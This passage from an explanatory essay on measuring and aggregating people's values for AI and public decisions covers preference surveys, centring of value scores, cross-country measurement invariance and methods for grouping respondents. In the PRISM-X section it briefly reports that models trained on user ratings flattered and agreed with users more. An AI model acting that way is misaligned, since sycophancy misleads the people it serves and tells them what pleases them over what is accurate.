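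To test whether people who prioritise factuality rate factual responses higher, Chen and colleagues needed to measure factuality. They measured each quality in three ways. The first was a simple text measure, such as the share of numbers and capitalised words for factuality, or the number of cautionary phrases for safety. The second combined 12 text features in the way that best predicted how people perceived the responses. The third used no text features, only other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response. The table shows roughly how many more rating points people gave for a given increase in a quality when that quality was one standard deviation higher among their priorities.

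| Measure of the quality | Extra points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text measure chosen to match the survey item | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Combination of 12 text features | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The last row suggests that the text measures were at fault. From the first row alone, a reader might conclude instead that people don't know what they want or don't mean what they say. Most of the text measures were poor. For example, cautionary phrases had almost no connection with how safe participants thought a response was. Using such phrases to measure safety is the same mistake as using irreligion to measure permissiveness, but here the data happened to include a better measure that revealed the mistake.

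A general preference for the better models explains only part of the result for perceived qualities. When Chen and colleagues removed each model's general reputation, the relationship shrank to 0.29, and when they paired each priority with the wrong quality, it vanished. Still, averages over many people's opinions contain less noise than a word count, which may explain part of the contrast. The effect is also small compared with that of length, which the survey did not cover. A response one standard deviation longer earned 5.56 more points.

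Participants' written comments were a better guide to the weight they gave length than their priorities were. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, even when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. This supports asking about the concrete features a decision will change, when researchers know them. For example, a planner may learn more from a resident's opinion on the height of wind turbines than from their rating of "landscape".

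Personal information barely improved Chen and colleagues' predictions of individuals' ratings. A model trained on everyone's ratings, with no personal information, put two responses in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding a person's stated priorities did not detectably help, and adding demographic information made the predictions worse. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from a better model of the whole population. People did differ consistently, especially in how much they cared about length. But with about six conversations per person, estimates of how much a person cared about different qualities from one half of their conversations were almost unrelated to estimates from the other half, with an average correlation of 0.02.

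*PRISM-X* tested personal models on the people they were meant for. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 took part. Of these, 92.0% agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. That is impressive, given that the share who used AI systems daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but endorsing one's own words is easier than producing them again. Nearly half edited the text, mostly lightly.

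Participants then compared four models without knowing which was which:

| Model | Chosen as best first response |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic model | 22.0% |
| Generic model with a written description of the person | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings. Adapting the model to the individual added about three percentage points, which was borderline statistically significant. Giving the generic model a description of the person made the results worse. Kirk and colleagues attribute much of this to shorter responses, and caution that they used small models and simple prompts.

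If people's tastes overlap as much as these results suggest, a pooled model can serve most of them without an accurate profile of each, which is fairly good news for collective decisions. Personal models added only a small benefit for preferences about helpfulness and length, but they might add more where people hold opposing values, as on religion or gun control.

Ratings are not entirely consistent either, so they shouldn't be treated as the true values against which stated priorities are judged. A participant's highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one in only 68.8% of cases, and the model they engaged with most was often different from both. More importantly, models trained on the ratings flattered and agreed with users more, and participants rewarded them for it. A person can enjoy flattery and still sincerely prefer an adviser who doesn't flatter. When ratings and stated priorities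 conflict, a city that wants to respect people's values therefore has some reason to trust the stated priorities.

### What people want for themselves and for everyone

People's personal values can also differ from their views about public decisions. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) showed 51 people in the United States two lists of ten principles for an AI system. They asked which list participants preferred personally and which they preferred for governing AI across the US population. One list drew on people's written reasons and on the general descriptions in PRISM, and included principles about impartiality and avoiding harm. The other, which a program had inferred from people's choices between responses, was mostly about clear and detailed answers.

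The first list won by 41 to 10 as a personal preference and by 40 to 10, with one tie, for governing. People's explanations differed more, so they seem to have thought about different things and still chosen the same list. Fairness came up in 7 explanations of the personal preference and 13 of the governing one, and safety in 5 and 8, while tone fell from 9 to 5.

Bell and colleagues asked another 50 people about individual principles from the lists. On a five-point scale, average personal agreement with principles from the first list was 4.44, and agreement that they were suitable for governing AI was 4.39. For the second list, the figures were 4.57 and 4.44. The differences between the two questions and between the two lists are within the margin of error, even though the result for the lists as a whole was lopsided. People who approve of every principle separately may still find that a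 list lacks something. A survey meant to test whether a group accepts its consensus value system should therefore show people all of it.

These results don't yet show that researchers can ask either question and get the same answer. Participants comparing the lists answered the personal question first and the governing question shortly afterwards, which encourages consistency. The totals also don't show how many people answered the two questions differently, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. The results may also be similar because hardly anyone objects to clear, friendly and accurate answers, for themselves or for others.

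For the values in the national surveys, how people live is more likely to differ from what they want government to promote. A devout person may follow every custom of their religion and firmly believe that a government should not promote it. The tradition portrait in the European Social Survey records that the person follows custom, but a program that uses it to guide public policy needs their view of what government should do.

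## Whether answers can be compared across people and countries

Even when a question measures the right value, two people who care about it equally may answer differently. One might mark nearly every portrait "very much like me", while the other rarely goes beyond "somewhat like me". The distance formula counts this gap as a disagreement about values. Countries can differ in the same way, and translation can introduce further differences.

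### Subtracting each person's average

In the original proposal for the values questionnaire, published by the European Social Survey (2023), Schwartz says it is critical to correct for differences in how people use the answer scale. He argues that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so researchers should measure how important each value is to a person relative to the others. One correction, called centring, subtracts a person's average answer to all 21 portraits from each of their value scores. The other keeps the scores unchanged and includes that average in the analysis as a control variable. GESIS recommends centring for comparing the priorities of individuals or groups.

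Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used centred scores to build AI advisers that matched or opposed the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain. The averages for four of the ten values were:

| Value | Raw score (1 to 6) | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 5.14 | 0.70 |
| Tradition | 4.57 | 0.14 |
| Hedonism | 4.31 | -0.12 |
| Stimulation | 3.59 | -0.85 |

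The raw score for hedonism lies between "somewhat like me" (4) and "like me" (5). The centred score is negative (-0.12) because the participants' average answer to all the portraits was higher, at about 4.43. They cared about pleasure, but slightly less than about most other things in the questionnaire. A programmer could easily misread the negative score as opposition to pleasure, since value interpretations use negative numbers for harm.

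Centred scores, which subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings, can't serve directly as value weights because weights have to be positive and add up to 1. Dividing each raw rating by the person's total gives valid weights, but they still depend on how high or low that person tends to rate everything. Suppose tradition and hedonism are the only two values, and one person rates them 6 and 4 while another rates them 3 and 1. Tradition then gets a weight of 0.6 for the first person and 0.75 for the second, although both rate it two points above hedonism. Centring would give both people the same scores, 1 for tradition and -1 for hedonism.

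If two people's ratings of two values differ only in overall level, whether their answers should count as the same depends on why one person's ratings are lower. That person may just rate cautiously, or may care little about either value. Centring subtracts each person's average rating from their answers, which removes the difference in level. Someone who rates everything 6 and someone who rates everything 2 both end up with zeros.

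Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's average rating across all values, which centering removes, can be informative. Among 54,673 respondents to the European Social Survey, this average correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. They suggest that people with high averages are more guided by values in general. But the well-being measures are also self-ratings, so a habit of giving favourable answers could produce the same correlations.

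Centring also changes what a score means. In the same data, tradition correlated with self-rated health at -0.10 before centring and -0.22 after it. After centring, a high score for tradition implies lower scores for other values, including stimulation, which healthier people tended to rate higher. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre, but oppose doing it routinely. *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* (Rudnev, 2021) responds that researchers rarely discuss the consequences of not centring, and presents a simulation in which centring gave more accurate value scores under some assumptions about what people's answers have in common.

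For a collective decision, whether to centre answers depends partly on whether people who care more should have more influence. Centring removes relevant information if they should, but loses little if everyone should count equally.

Neither correction changes how widely a person's answers are spread. One respondent may use the whole scale from 1 to 6 while another uses only 3 and 4. Schwartz assumes that such differences are real, and warns that standardising each person's spread would magnify random errors. If he is wrong about some respondents, those who habitually choose the ends of the scale will appear to have extreme values and will have extra influence on the consensus at high exponents.

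### Three levels of measurement invariance

Centring cannot fix a single portrait that people read differently in one country, perhaps because the translation of "customs" suggests churchgoing. Psychologists look for such problems by testing for measurement invariance. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, give the underlying equation:

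$$y_{ij}=\nu_j+\lambda_j f_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is how much the value really matters to person $i$ in country $j$, and $y_{ij}$ is the person's answer to one question. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how much the answer rises when the value matters one unit more. The intercept $\nu_j$ is the answer one would expect from someone whose $f_{ij}$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. There are three levels of invariance, and each adds a requirement:

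| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which value | Whether people distinguish the same values |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How a value relates to other things, such as attitudes |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the value |

Suppose that Danes and Spaniards care equally about a value, but the Spanish wording makes the portrait easier to identify with and raises every Spanish answer by 0.5. The Spanish average will then be 0.5 higher because of the wording alone. A researcher could still test whether Spaniards who care more about the value are more opposed to immigration, because adding 0.5 to all their answers does not change that relationship. But the distance formula subtracts one country's number from another's, so it requires scalar invariance.

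These tests need several questions per value. With only one, researchers cannot tell whether a higher average comes from a higher intercept or from people caring more about the value. The value weights of Trevorrow and Ajmeri and of Lera-Leri and colleagues are based on single questions, so nobody can test whether the weights are comparable without using other questions.

An invariance test can miss a bias even when several questions measure each value. If a country's respondents are more inclined to agree with every portrait for a value, the difference will appear in the model as a difference in the value itself, and the test will not detect the problem. Centring can remove such a shift if it affects all the values equally, so passing the test does not make centring unnecessary.

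### What the tests found

Davidov and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 39,596 people in the 20 countries of the first round. They could not separate all ten values statistically, because the answers for some neighbouring values were too closely related. They merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven.

When loadings were held equal across countries, the model fitted reasonably well, scoring 0.91 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. When intercepts were held equal as well, the index fell to 0.82. Zercher and colleagues cite a guideline under which a fall of more than 0.01 is a warning sign, to be confirmed with a second index. Davidov and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare how values relate to attitudes across all 20 countries, but could compare average levels of those values only within smaller sets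 of countries.

Denmark and Spain are one such set, once the model allows five of the 21 intercepts to differ. In that model, Spaniards put 0.91 points more weight on security than Danes do, and Danes put 0.40 points more on hedonism. The portrait about modesty was one of the five exceptions, but the portrait about following customs was not. Trevorrow and Ajmeri measure tradition with only the customs portrait, so, at least for these two countries, their narrower measure avoids an item whose intercept is known to differ.

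Exact equality is arguably too strict a standard, since tiny differences in wording are unavoidable, so approximate tests allow small differences. Zercher and colleagues applied both kinds of test to universalism, the only value with three portraits, using answers from 173,071 people in 15 countries over six rounds, which gave 90 combinations of country and round. The exact test supported comparing average levels in 37 of these combinations, and the approximate test in 73. Switzerland and Denmark failed the exact test in every round.

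The choice of method affected the conclusions. In the raw scores, universalism became considerably more important in Poland between 2002 and 2012 and did not change in Ireland. The approximate model showed no change in Poland and a slight rise in Ireland.

However, the approximate result is only partly reassuring. The model is based on the assumption that most differences between intercepts are within about 0.22 points, twice the gap of 0.11 that Davidov and colleagues found between Danes and Spaniards on self-direction. The accepted model's fit was also marginal, at 0.052 on a measure where about 0.5 indicates a good fit.

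Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to the whole questionnaire in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, again with 15 countries and six rounds. Their reported sample of 274,447 may include other countries, since Zercher and colleagues give a much lower count for 15 countries. They grouped the values into four broad ones. Openness to change and self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement, passed the invariance test in almost all rounds. Self-transcendence and conservation passed only for a subset of countries. Tradition belongs to conservation, so a consensus that includes tradition is less well supported than one about power or achievement.

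The most extensive test, *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries*, covers 374,565 people in 11 survey rounds from 2002 to 2024. With all years pooled, patterns of average values were comparable across countries. But when each country in each round was treated as a separate sample, there was evidence that results might not be comparable. Pooling two decades of answers may conceal shifts that matter in any one round. This is relevant because a system that represents people's values in a current decision would normally use only one round.

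Comparisons over time are also less secure than they once seemed. *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* (Davidov, 2008) found that researchers could compare average levels between the first two rounds within each of 19 countries. Over the whole period to 2024, only 17 of the 35 countries that took part repeatedly had even metric invariance. A government whose citizens score lower on tradition than they did 15 years ago therefore cannot be sure their values have changed, because they may now understand the portraits differently.

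This process starts again with the revised questionnaire. Sommer and colleagues expect the relative importance of the values to remain largely stable, but say that researchers cannot check this or test for invariance until they have the data. The new version has one item each for tradition and hedonism, so researchers cannot test either value on its own. In trial interviews, some Ukrainian refugees in Germany asked whether to describe themselves before the war or at present, so the designers added "now" to the instructions. Without that word, two refugees with the same values could have given different answers by describing different periods of their lives.

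*Context Matters* proposes that people in different countries understand the 2017 European Values Study's questions about global solidarity differently because of their economic, political and cultural circumstances.

A researcher can leave out a country whose answers are not comparable, but this is harder for someone designing a collective decision, because the decision would still affect the people who live there.

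### Averaging ordered answers

Comparing average scores also requires an assumption about how far apart the survey answers are, since only their order is known. Invariance tests do not settle this. Suppose everyone in one group answers 3 on a five-point scale, while half of a second group answers 2 and the other half 5. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so the second group seems to care more. Now suppose the gap between 2 and 3 is larger than the others, and recode the five answers as 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5. The answers keep their order, but the averages become 4 and 3.5, so the first group seems to care more.

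There is a simple way to find out whether this can happen. If $c_k$ is the number assigned to answer $k$, a group's average on a five-point scale is

$$c_1+\sum_{k=1}^{4}(c_{k+1}-c_k)\,P(\text{answer}>k)$$

where $P(\text{answer}>k)$ is the share of the group that answers above $k$. Every step $c_{k+1}-c_k$ is positive. So if one group has at least as large a share above every point on the scale, its average will be at least as high however the analyst spaces the answers. In the example, the first group has more people above 2 (100% against 50%), but the second has more above 3 (50% against none), so the spacing decides. An analyst can make this check for any two countries from a table of percentages.

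It is doubtful that the six answers to each portrait are equally spaced. Four of them express some resemblance, from "very much like me" to "a little like me", and the next is "not like me". The step from a little resemblance to none could easily be larger than the step from "like me" to "very much like me". Centring also relies on equal spacing, because it subtracts an average of 21 answers.

Davidov and colleagues defend treating the answers as numbers by citing simulations in which doing so rarely led to a wrong conclusion about invariance. The simulations support the conclusion about invariance, but they do not show that two countries' averages would stay in the same order if the answers were spaced differently.

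Taking the median of individual answers avoids the problem, because the same person is in the middle however the answers are spaced. But Trevorrow and Ajmeri average the answers within each country first, so the spacing affects their figures before the program applies an exponent. Lera-Leri and colleagues' value weights are shares of respondents, so they depend on where the researchers divide the four answers, not on the spacing.

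### How errors reach the consensus

According to GESIS, the alphas for the ten value scores in the 2012 round ranged from 0.40 for tradition to 0.72 for achievement. With an alpha of 0.40, random error in one person's tradition score has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the six-point scale. Averaging over 1,500 people reduces this to about 0.02. The main threat to a country's average is therefore an error that its respondents share, such as one caused by a misleading translation.

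What such an error does to the consensus depends on the aggregation rule and on which country has the error. Take the five countries with equal influence, whose weights for religiosity run from 0.22 in the Czech Republic to 0.94 in Georgia, and suppose that one country's true figure is 0.10 lower than recorded. The consensus is then too high by these amounts:

| Rule | Error in Georgia (the highest) | Error in Germany (the middle) |
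|---|---|---|
| Median ($p = 1$) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mean ($p = 2$) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| $p = 3$ | 0.033 | 0.015 |
| Midpoint ($p = \infty$) | 0.05 | 0 |

The median and the midpoint are vulnerable to errors in different countries. The mean of five equally weighted countries shifts by a fifth of any one country's error. If the weights are unequal, the mean shifts by the error multiplied by that country's share of the total weight.

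The midpoint is especially vulnerable to error because it uses only the highest and lowest countries' figures. A country can have the highest recorded figure because its people really are the most religious, because they understand the question differently, or both. The figures at the two ends are therefore more likely than others to contain large errors that push them outwards.

Independent errors also affect the mean less when there are many countries. If each of the 34 countries had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.009 ($0.05/\sqrt{34}$). For the midpoint, the standard deviation would be about 0.035 ($0.05/\sqrt{2}$), provided that the same two countries stayed at the ends. The mean loses this advantage when countries share an error. If the question overstated religiosity by 0.05 everywhere, all three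 rules would be wrong by 0.05.

### Remedies and their costs

Some remedies work on existing answers. Alignment methods allow some loadings and intercepts to differ between countries. They estimate each country's average so that most questions behave almost identically everywhere and the remaining differences are limited to as few loadings and intercepts as possible. *Life satisfaction around the world* applied such a method to five questions in 72 national groups. Depending on the question, the loadings were comparable in 55 to 69 groups, but the intercepts in only 38 to 47.

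Alignment relies on most questions working the same way across groups. In *Strong-ties and weak-ties rationalities*, a comparison of four societies, researchers removed questions that behaved differently in two or more of them. They then found differences in at most 12.5% of the remaining loadings and intercepts, well below a recommended limit of 25%. Removing questions is difficult with the European Social Survey's 21 portraits, because only two portraits measure most values. Removing one would leave a single question that nobody could test.

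A designer can also replace raw averages with averages estimated by the model, which account for differences in particular questions. *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales* recommends this for comparing emotions across all countries in the European Social Survey, or else using raw averages only within suitable subgroups. However, such models usually set one country's average to zero and express the others as differences from it. Someone still has to turn those differences into value weights, and the tests don't provide a rule for this.

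Other remedies require new questions, such as anchoring vignettes, in which respondents rate an imaginary person on the same scale as themselves. Suppose a vignette describes Maria, who keeps her family's holiday customs but ignores most others. Two respondents both rate their own attachment to tradition as 4, but one rates Maria 5 and the other rates her 3. The first therefore considers themselves less traditional than Maria, and the second considers themselves more traditional. The European Social Survey's portraits don't provide this common reference point because respondents never rate the people described.

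Vignettes work only if everyone understands Maria's behaviour in the same way and judges her by the standard they apply to themselves. Someone from a village where everybody keeps the customs may see her as a rebel, while someone from a large city may see her as a conservative. Using three vignettes for each of the ten values would also lengthen the questionnaire from 21 questions to 51.

Ranking prevents people from rating every value highly, because anyone who ranks ten values gives them an average rank of 5.5. Like centring, ranking discards how much a person cares about values overall, as well as how much more they care about one value than another. Respondents may have to invent an order for values they consider equally important. A misleading translation can still move a value up or down the list.

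Asking respondents to make trade-offs between pairs of values can recover some of the distances between them, especially if the question states how much of each value is at stake. But ten values make 45 pairs, so respondents may get tired and start to answer carelessly. Differences in translation can still affect the answers.

The easiest precaution is to check how large an error would have to be to change the result. In the 34-country data with equal influence, religiosity leads under the mean with 0.535. Even if Georgia's figure were 0 instead of 0.94, the mean would fall only to about 0.507, so no error in Georgia's figure alone could reverse the order. The tie at the median is much more fragile, because permissiveness would come first if Russia's figure of 0.51 were too high by 0.02.

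## Dividing respondents into groups

A country average is calculated from individuals' answers, but even an accurate one may describe very few of the country's inhabitants. Lera-Leri and colleagues and Trevorrow and Ajmeri still treat each country as a single agent with one value system. *Cultures and Persons* gives a practical reason why culture researchers tend to treat countries as units: survey answers are easy to average by country, and figures on wealth and inequality already exist for countries.

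### Differences within and between countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three datasets that measured values differently. The first covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, the second 42,359 people in 19 European countries who answered Schwartz's portraits, and the third 84,887 people in 62 countries who took part in the World Values Survey. Countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Only conformity seemed likely to be a value that members of a culture share and that distinguishes them from other cultures. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out the explanation that people used the answer scale differently.

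The same seems to be true of what people take values to mean. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* found that the examples people spontaneously give of a value in most cases varied more within countries than between them.

Researchers express such comparisons as a share of variance:

$$\text{share between countries}=\frac{\text{variance of the country averages}}{\text{variance of all individual answers}}$$

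The share of variation in answers that lies between countries is 0% if all countries have the same average and 100% if everybody agrees with their compatriots. In the latest World Values Survey, it is about 9% for views on science, 26% for religion and 31% for sexuality, and it does not exceed 50% for any question. The 34-country value systems use questions about religion, divorce and homosexual parents, so they cover topics on which countries differ unusually strongly.

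Even there, most of the disagreement is within countries. In the five countries from the worked example, between 22% and 94% of respondents call religion important, and the variance of the five shares is 0.074. If respondents score 1 for calling religion important and 0 otherwise, and each country has equal weight, the total variance is 0.474 × 0.526, or 0.249. Differences between countries therefore account for about 30% of the variance, even though the five include the most and least religious countries in the data.

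The residuals of a consensus among countries leave out the 70% of the variation that lies within countries. If the program combined individuals at $p = 2$ instead of countries, the consensus would still be 0.474, but the average squared distance from it would be 0.249 rather than 0.074. A decision-maker who looks only at the countries' residuals will think that people are much closer to agreement than they are.

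### A country as a mixture of people

Suppose everyone in one country gives tradition and hedonism a weight of 0.5 each. In a second country, half the people give tradition 0.9 and hedonism 0.1, and the other half do the reverse. Both countries have the same average weights, so a program that treats each country as a single agent represents them identically. Now suppose a policy harms tradition (-0.9) and promotes hedonism (1). Everyone in the first country scores it 0.05, which is close to indifference. In the second, half the people score it -0.71 and half score it 0.81, so the average is also 0.05, although nobody there is close to indifferent.

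Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, propose describing a country by how many of its people belong to each of ten types derived from Schwartz's circle of values. A person of the stimulation type, for example, ranks stimulation first, its neighbours hedonism and self-direction next, and values on the opposite side of the circle, such as tradition, last. A program correlates each respondent's centred scores with the ten ideal rankings and assigns the respondent to the type with the highest correlation. If no correlation reaches 0.5, the respondent remains unclassified.

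Witte and colleagues applied this to the 2012 and 2014 rounds of the European Social Survey, which together covered 30 countries. The table combines some of their types and gives percentages of respondents.

| Country | Universalism or benevolence | Self-direction | Conformity or tradition | Other types | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (2014) | 56.9 | 12.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 21.3 |
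| Switzerland (2014) | 36.3 | 14.0 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 34.5 |
| Hungary (2014) | 16.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 14.2 | 53.0 |
| Bulgaria (2012) | 14.3 | 2.1 | 35.8 | 10.9 | 36.8 |

The Swiss value system in the first worked example contained only tradition and hedonism. In the 2014 data, 3.4% of Swiss respondents belong to the tradition type and 1.6% to the hedonism type. The weights of the two values may be correct relative to each other, but very few Swiss people put either value first.

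About 30% of all respondents fit none of the ten types. Witte and colleagues regard these respondents' priorities as erratic, but random error is another likely explanation, because most scores are based on only two portraits and even someone with very orderly values can give a few careless answers. The boundaries between types are also blurred. The ideal rankings for conformity and tradition correlate at 0.99, so a tiny change in a person's answers can move them from one type to the other. Combining the two types, as in the table, avoids most of this problem.

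To turn a distribution into a decision, a designer could give each type its own value system and weight its influence by its share of the population, but Schwartz's theory would then fix the groups in advance. Computer scientists have mostly preferred to let a program find groups in the data.

### Groups formed by tolerance

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues start from the idea that people can only share a value system if none of them has to give up too much. Each person has two confidence bounds, one for value weights and one for value interpretations, which state how much deviation they will accept. The program then proceeds in rounds:

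1. It links two people if both their weights and their interpretations are closer together than the stricter person's bounds allow.
2. Everyone moves a little towards the people they are linked to, while a second force pulls them back towards their own original values. That force weakens over time.
3. The program measures the distances again, removes links that have become too long and adds any new ones that are now short enough.

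Participants connected by a chain of links eventually hold the same value system and form a group. Nobody needs to send their answers to a central computer, which could matter for sensitive decisions. In the published tests, however, any two participants could be linked in each round.

The number of groups depends heavily on the bounds. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of participants and gave everyone the same bounds, set at the first quartile, median, third quartile or maximum of those distances.

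| Bounds | Groups among 876 energy-survey participants | Groups among European countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | not run |

With the strictest bounds, the energy survey produced one large group and many small ones, often with a single member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the eight groups because they give participants nearly the same range of utilities as the 45 groups and are much easier to interpret.

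The eight groups have very different priorities. Two rank supplying energy to the rest of the country first, while another ranks it last. Two others rank the market first. Participants overall had given these two options the fewest points. The published rankings don't include group sizes, so a council cannot tell from them how many residents each group contains.

Participants' utilities improve as the number of groups grows, but this is not evidence that the groups are real. Someone in a group of one agrees perfectly with the group, so any method that creates enough groups will score well on this measure. A better test would be whether the same groups appeared in a second sample of residents, or in the same residents' answers a month later.

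The method can also fail in its stated aim of keeping a group's value system within every member's bounds, measured from that member's original position. This is because the linking rule compares people's current positions, which have already moved. Suppose five people start at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on some judgement, and none accepts a distance of more than 0.25. Each is close enough to the next to form a link, so all five belong to one chain. If they settle on 0.5, the people at the two ends have moved by 0.4, more than the 0.25 they accept. A designer could prevent this by checking each member's distance from their original answers before accepting an agreement.

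A second problem is that the utility formula, which gives people more influence over the values they weight heavily, also applies to the weights themselves. With only two values, somebody who gives religiosity a weight of $a$ loses the following amount from a consensus weight of $x$:

$$(x-a)^2\left[\frac{1}{(1-a)^2}+\frac{1}{a^2}\right]$$

The term in square brackets acts as an influence weight, which is about 10 for Germany ($a = 0.36$) and 279 for Georgia ($a = 0.94$). If the five countries formed one group, the consensus that maximises total utility would be 0.83, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.474. One very one-sided member can therefore set the weights of almost any group it joins.

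### The two European blocs

At the median bounds, the European countries split in two. One bloc consists mainly of Eastern European countries, together with Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity. The other is mostly Western European and leans towards permissiveness. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues write that the religious bloc judges both divorce and homosexual parenthood more favourably, which would be a remarkable finding. The country data suggest that they swapped the labels:

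| | Parenthood, religious | Parenthood, non-religious | Divorce, religious | Divorce, non-religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc labelled as leaning religious | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Germany (36% religious) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Bloc labelled as leaning permissive | -0.62 | -0.38 | -0.37 | 0.15 |
| Georgia (94% religious) | -0.71 | -0.60 | -0.50 | -0.32 |

Germany almost matches the bloc labelled religious, and Georgia is far closer to the one labelled permissive. Swapping the labels gives the expected result, with the more religious bloc disapproving of homosexual parenthood and mostly disapproving of divorce.

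The split changes the conclusion about divorce. When Lera-Leri and colleagues combined all the countries, the weighted score for divorce was positive at every exponent. In the Eastern bloc, it is positive only if permissiveness has a weight above about 0.71, and the weight is lower than that because the bloc leans towards religiosity. In the combined score, strong approval in the other bloc had outweighed majority disapproval in this one. The two blocs disagree on homosexual parenthood whatever the weights, because all the judgements in one are positive and all those in the other are negative.

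### One meaning, several value systems

Both the weights and the interpretations can differ between these groups. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, the whole society instead shares one meaning of each value, and groups differ only in their weights. The shared meaning, which the paper calls a grounding, is a function that takes an option and returns how far it promotes each value. The advantage is that a weight of 0.7 for comfort refers to the same thing in every group.

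The researchers tested this on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The program had to explain the choices in terms of three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. It alternates between assigning each person to the value system that best predicts their choices and adjusting each group's weights to predict its members' choices better. Occasional random changes help it avoid getting stuck on poor solutions.

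Two measures pull in opposite directions. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their group's value system predicts correctly, averaged over everybody. Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar value systems disagree, so it is low if two groups are nearly the same. The program tries to make this ratio large:

$$\frac{\text{conciseness}}{1-\text{representativeness}}$$

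With a single value system, representativeness was 80.7%, and comfort received practically all the weight. With three, it rose to 84.5%:

| Group | Average size | Main weights | Over-represented travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | None clearly |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | Business (23%, against 9% overall) |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | Shopping (16%, against 8% overall) |

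The program had no data on why people were travelling, so the link with business and shopping trips is good evidence that the groups are meaningful. The link also suggests that the groups need not be types of people, since the same person might belong to the time group on a business trip and the cost group on a shopping trip.

The case for three value systems is weaker. The gain of 3.8 percentage points is about one more correct prediction for every three people, who each made nine choices. Some of that gain is automatic, because the program assigns each person to the group that best fits their choices. The ratio above was highest with two groups, but the researchers chose three because two hardly improved on one.

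Defining the values correctly may matter more than the number of groups. The respondents never said what comfort meant to them. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains, and let the program decide the 28% of cases where the two conflicted. The learned meaning matched these definitions perfectly, but that shows only that the program learned what the researchers told it. When they no longer required the program to follow the definitions strictly, a single value system predicted 89.5% of choices, more than three value systems did with the definitions enforced. An unrestricted model with no values reached 96.4%, although it may partly have memorised the answers. People who seem to have different priorities may therefore have similar ones that the chosen values describe badly.

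*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to sequences of decisions, such as a firefighter's actions during a rescue. For each group, the program learns a set of weights and a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. People compare sequences of actions while the program is still learning, so that their answers concern behaviour it might adopt.

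The tests used only simulated people. In a firefighting scenario with 15 agents and five value systems, the program usually found four or five groups and predicted 96.8% of the agents' preferences. In a driving scenario with 28 agents and 14 value systems, it found four to six groups and predicted 90.8%. A few groups can apparently represent many value systems fairly well if some of those systems lead to similar choices. But the researchers gave all the simulated agents the same meaning for each value, so the tests did not cover disagreements about meaning, as in the example of security and guns. The researchers accept that a shared meaning may not exist in multicultural societies.

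### Agreement across opinion groups

Dividing respondents into groups can also help to find what they have in common. The best-known example among AI developers is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 US adults helped write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes of "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on the statements they saw.

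The project used Polis, an online platform for large consultations, which finds groups from the votes alone. It arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis then reduces the columns to two dimensions that preserve as much of the variation as possible, so that people who vote alike appear close together on a map. Finally, a clustering algorithm divides the map into groups, and in this case it found two.

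To select principles, the project used group-aware consensus. For each statement, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares:

$$\prod_g \frac{A_g+1}{S_g+2}$$

$A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agree with the statement, and $S_g$ is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with only a couple of votes from getting an extreme score.

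Suppose one group has 80 members and the other has 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 0.939 × 0.227 = 0.21 |
| Second | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.695 × 0.682 = 0.47 |

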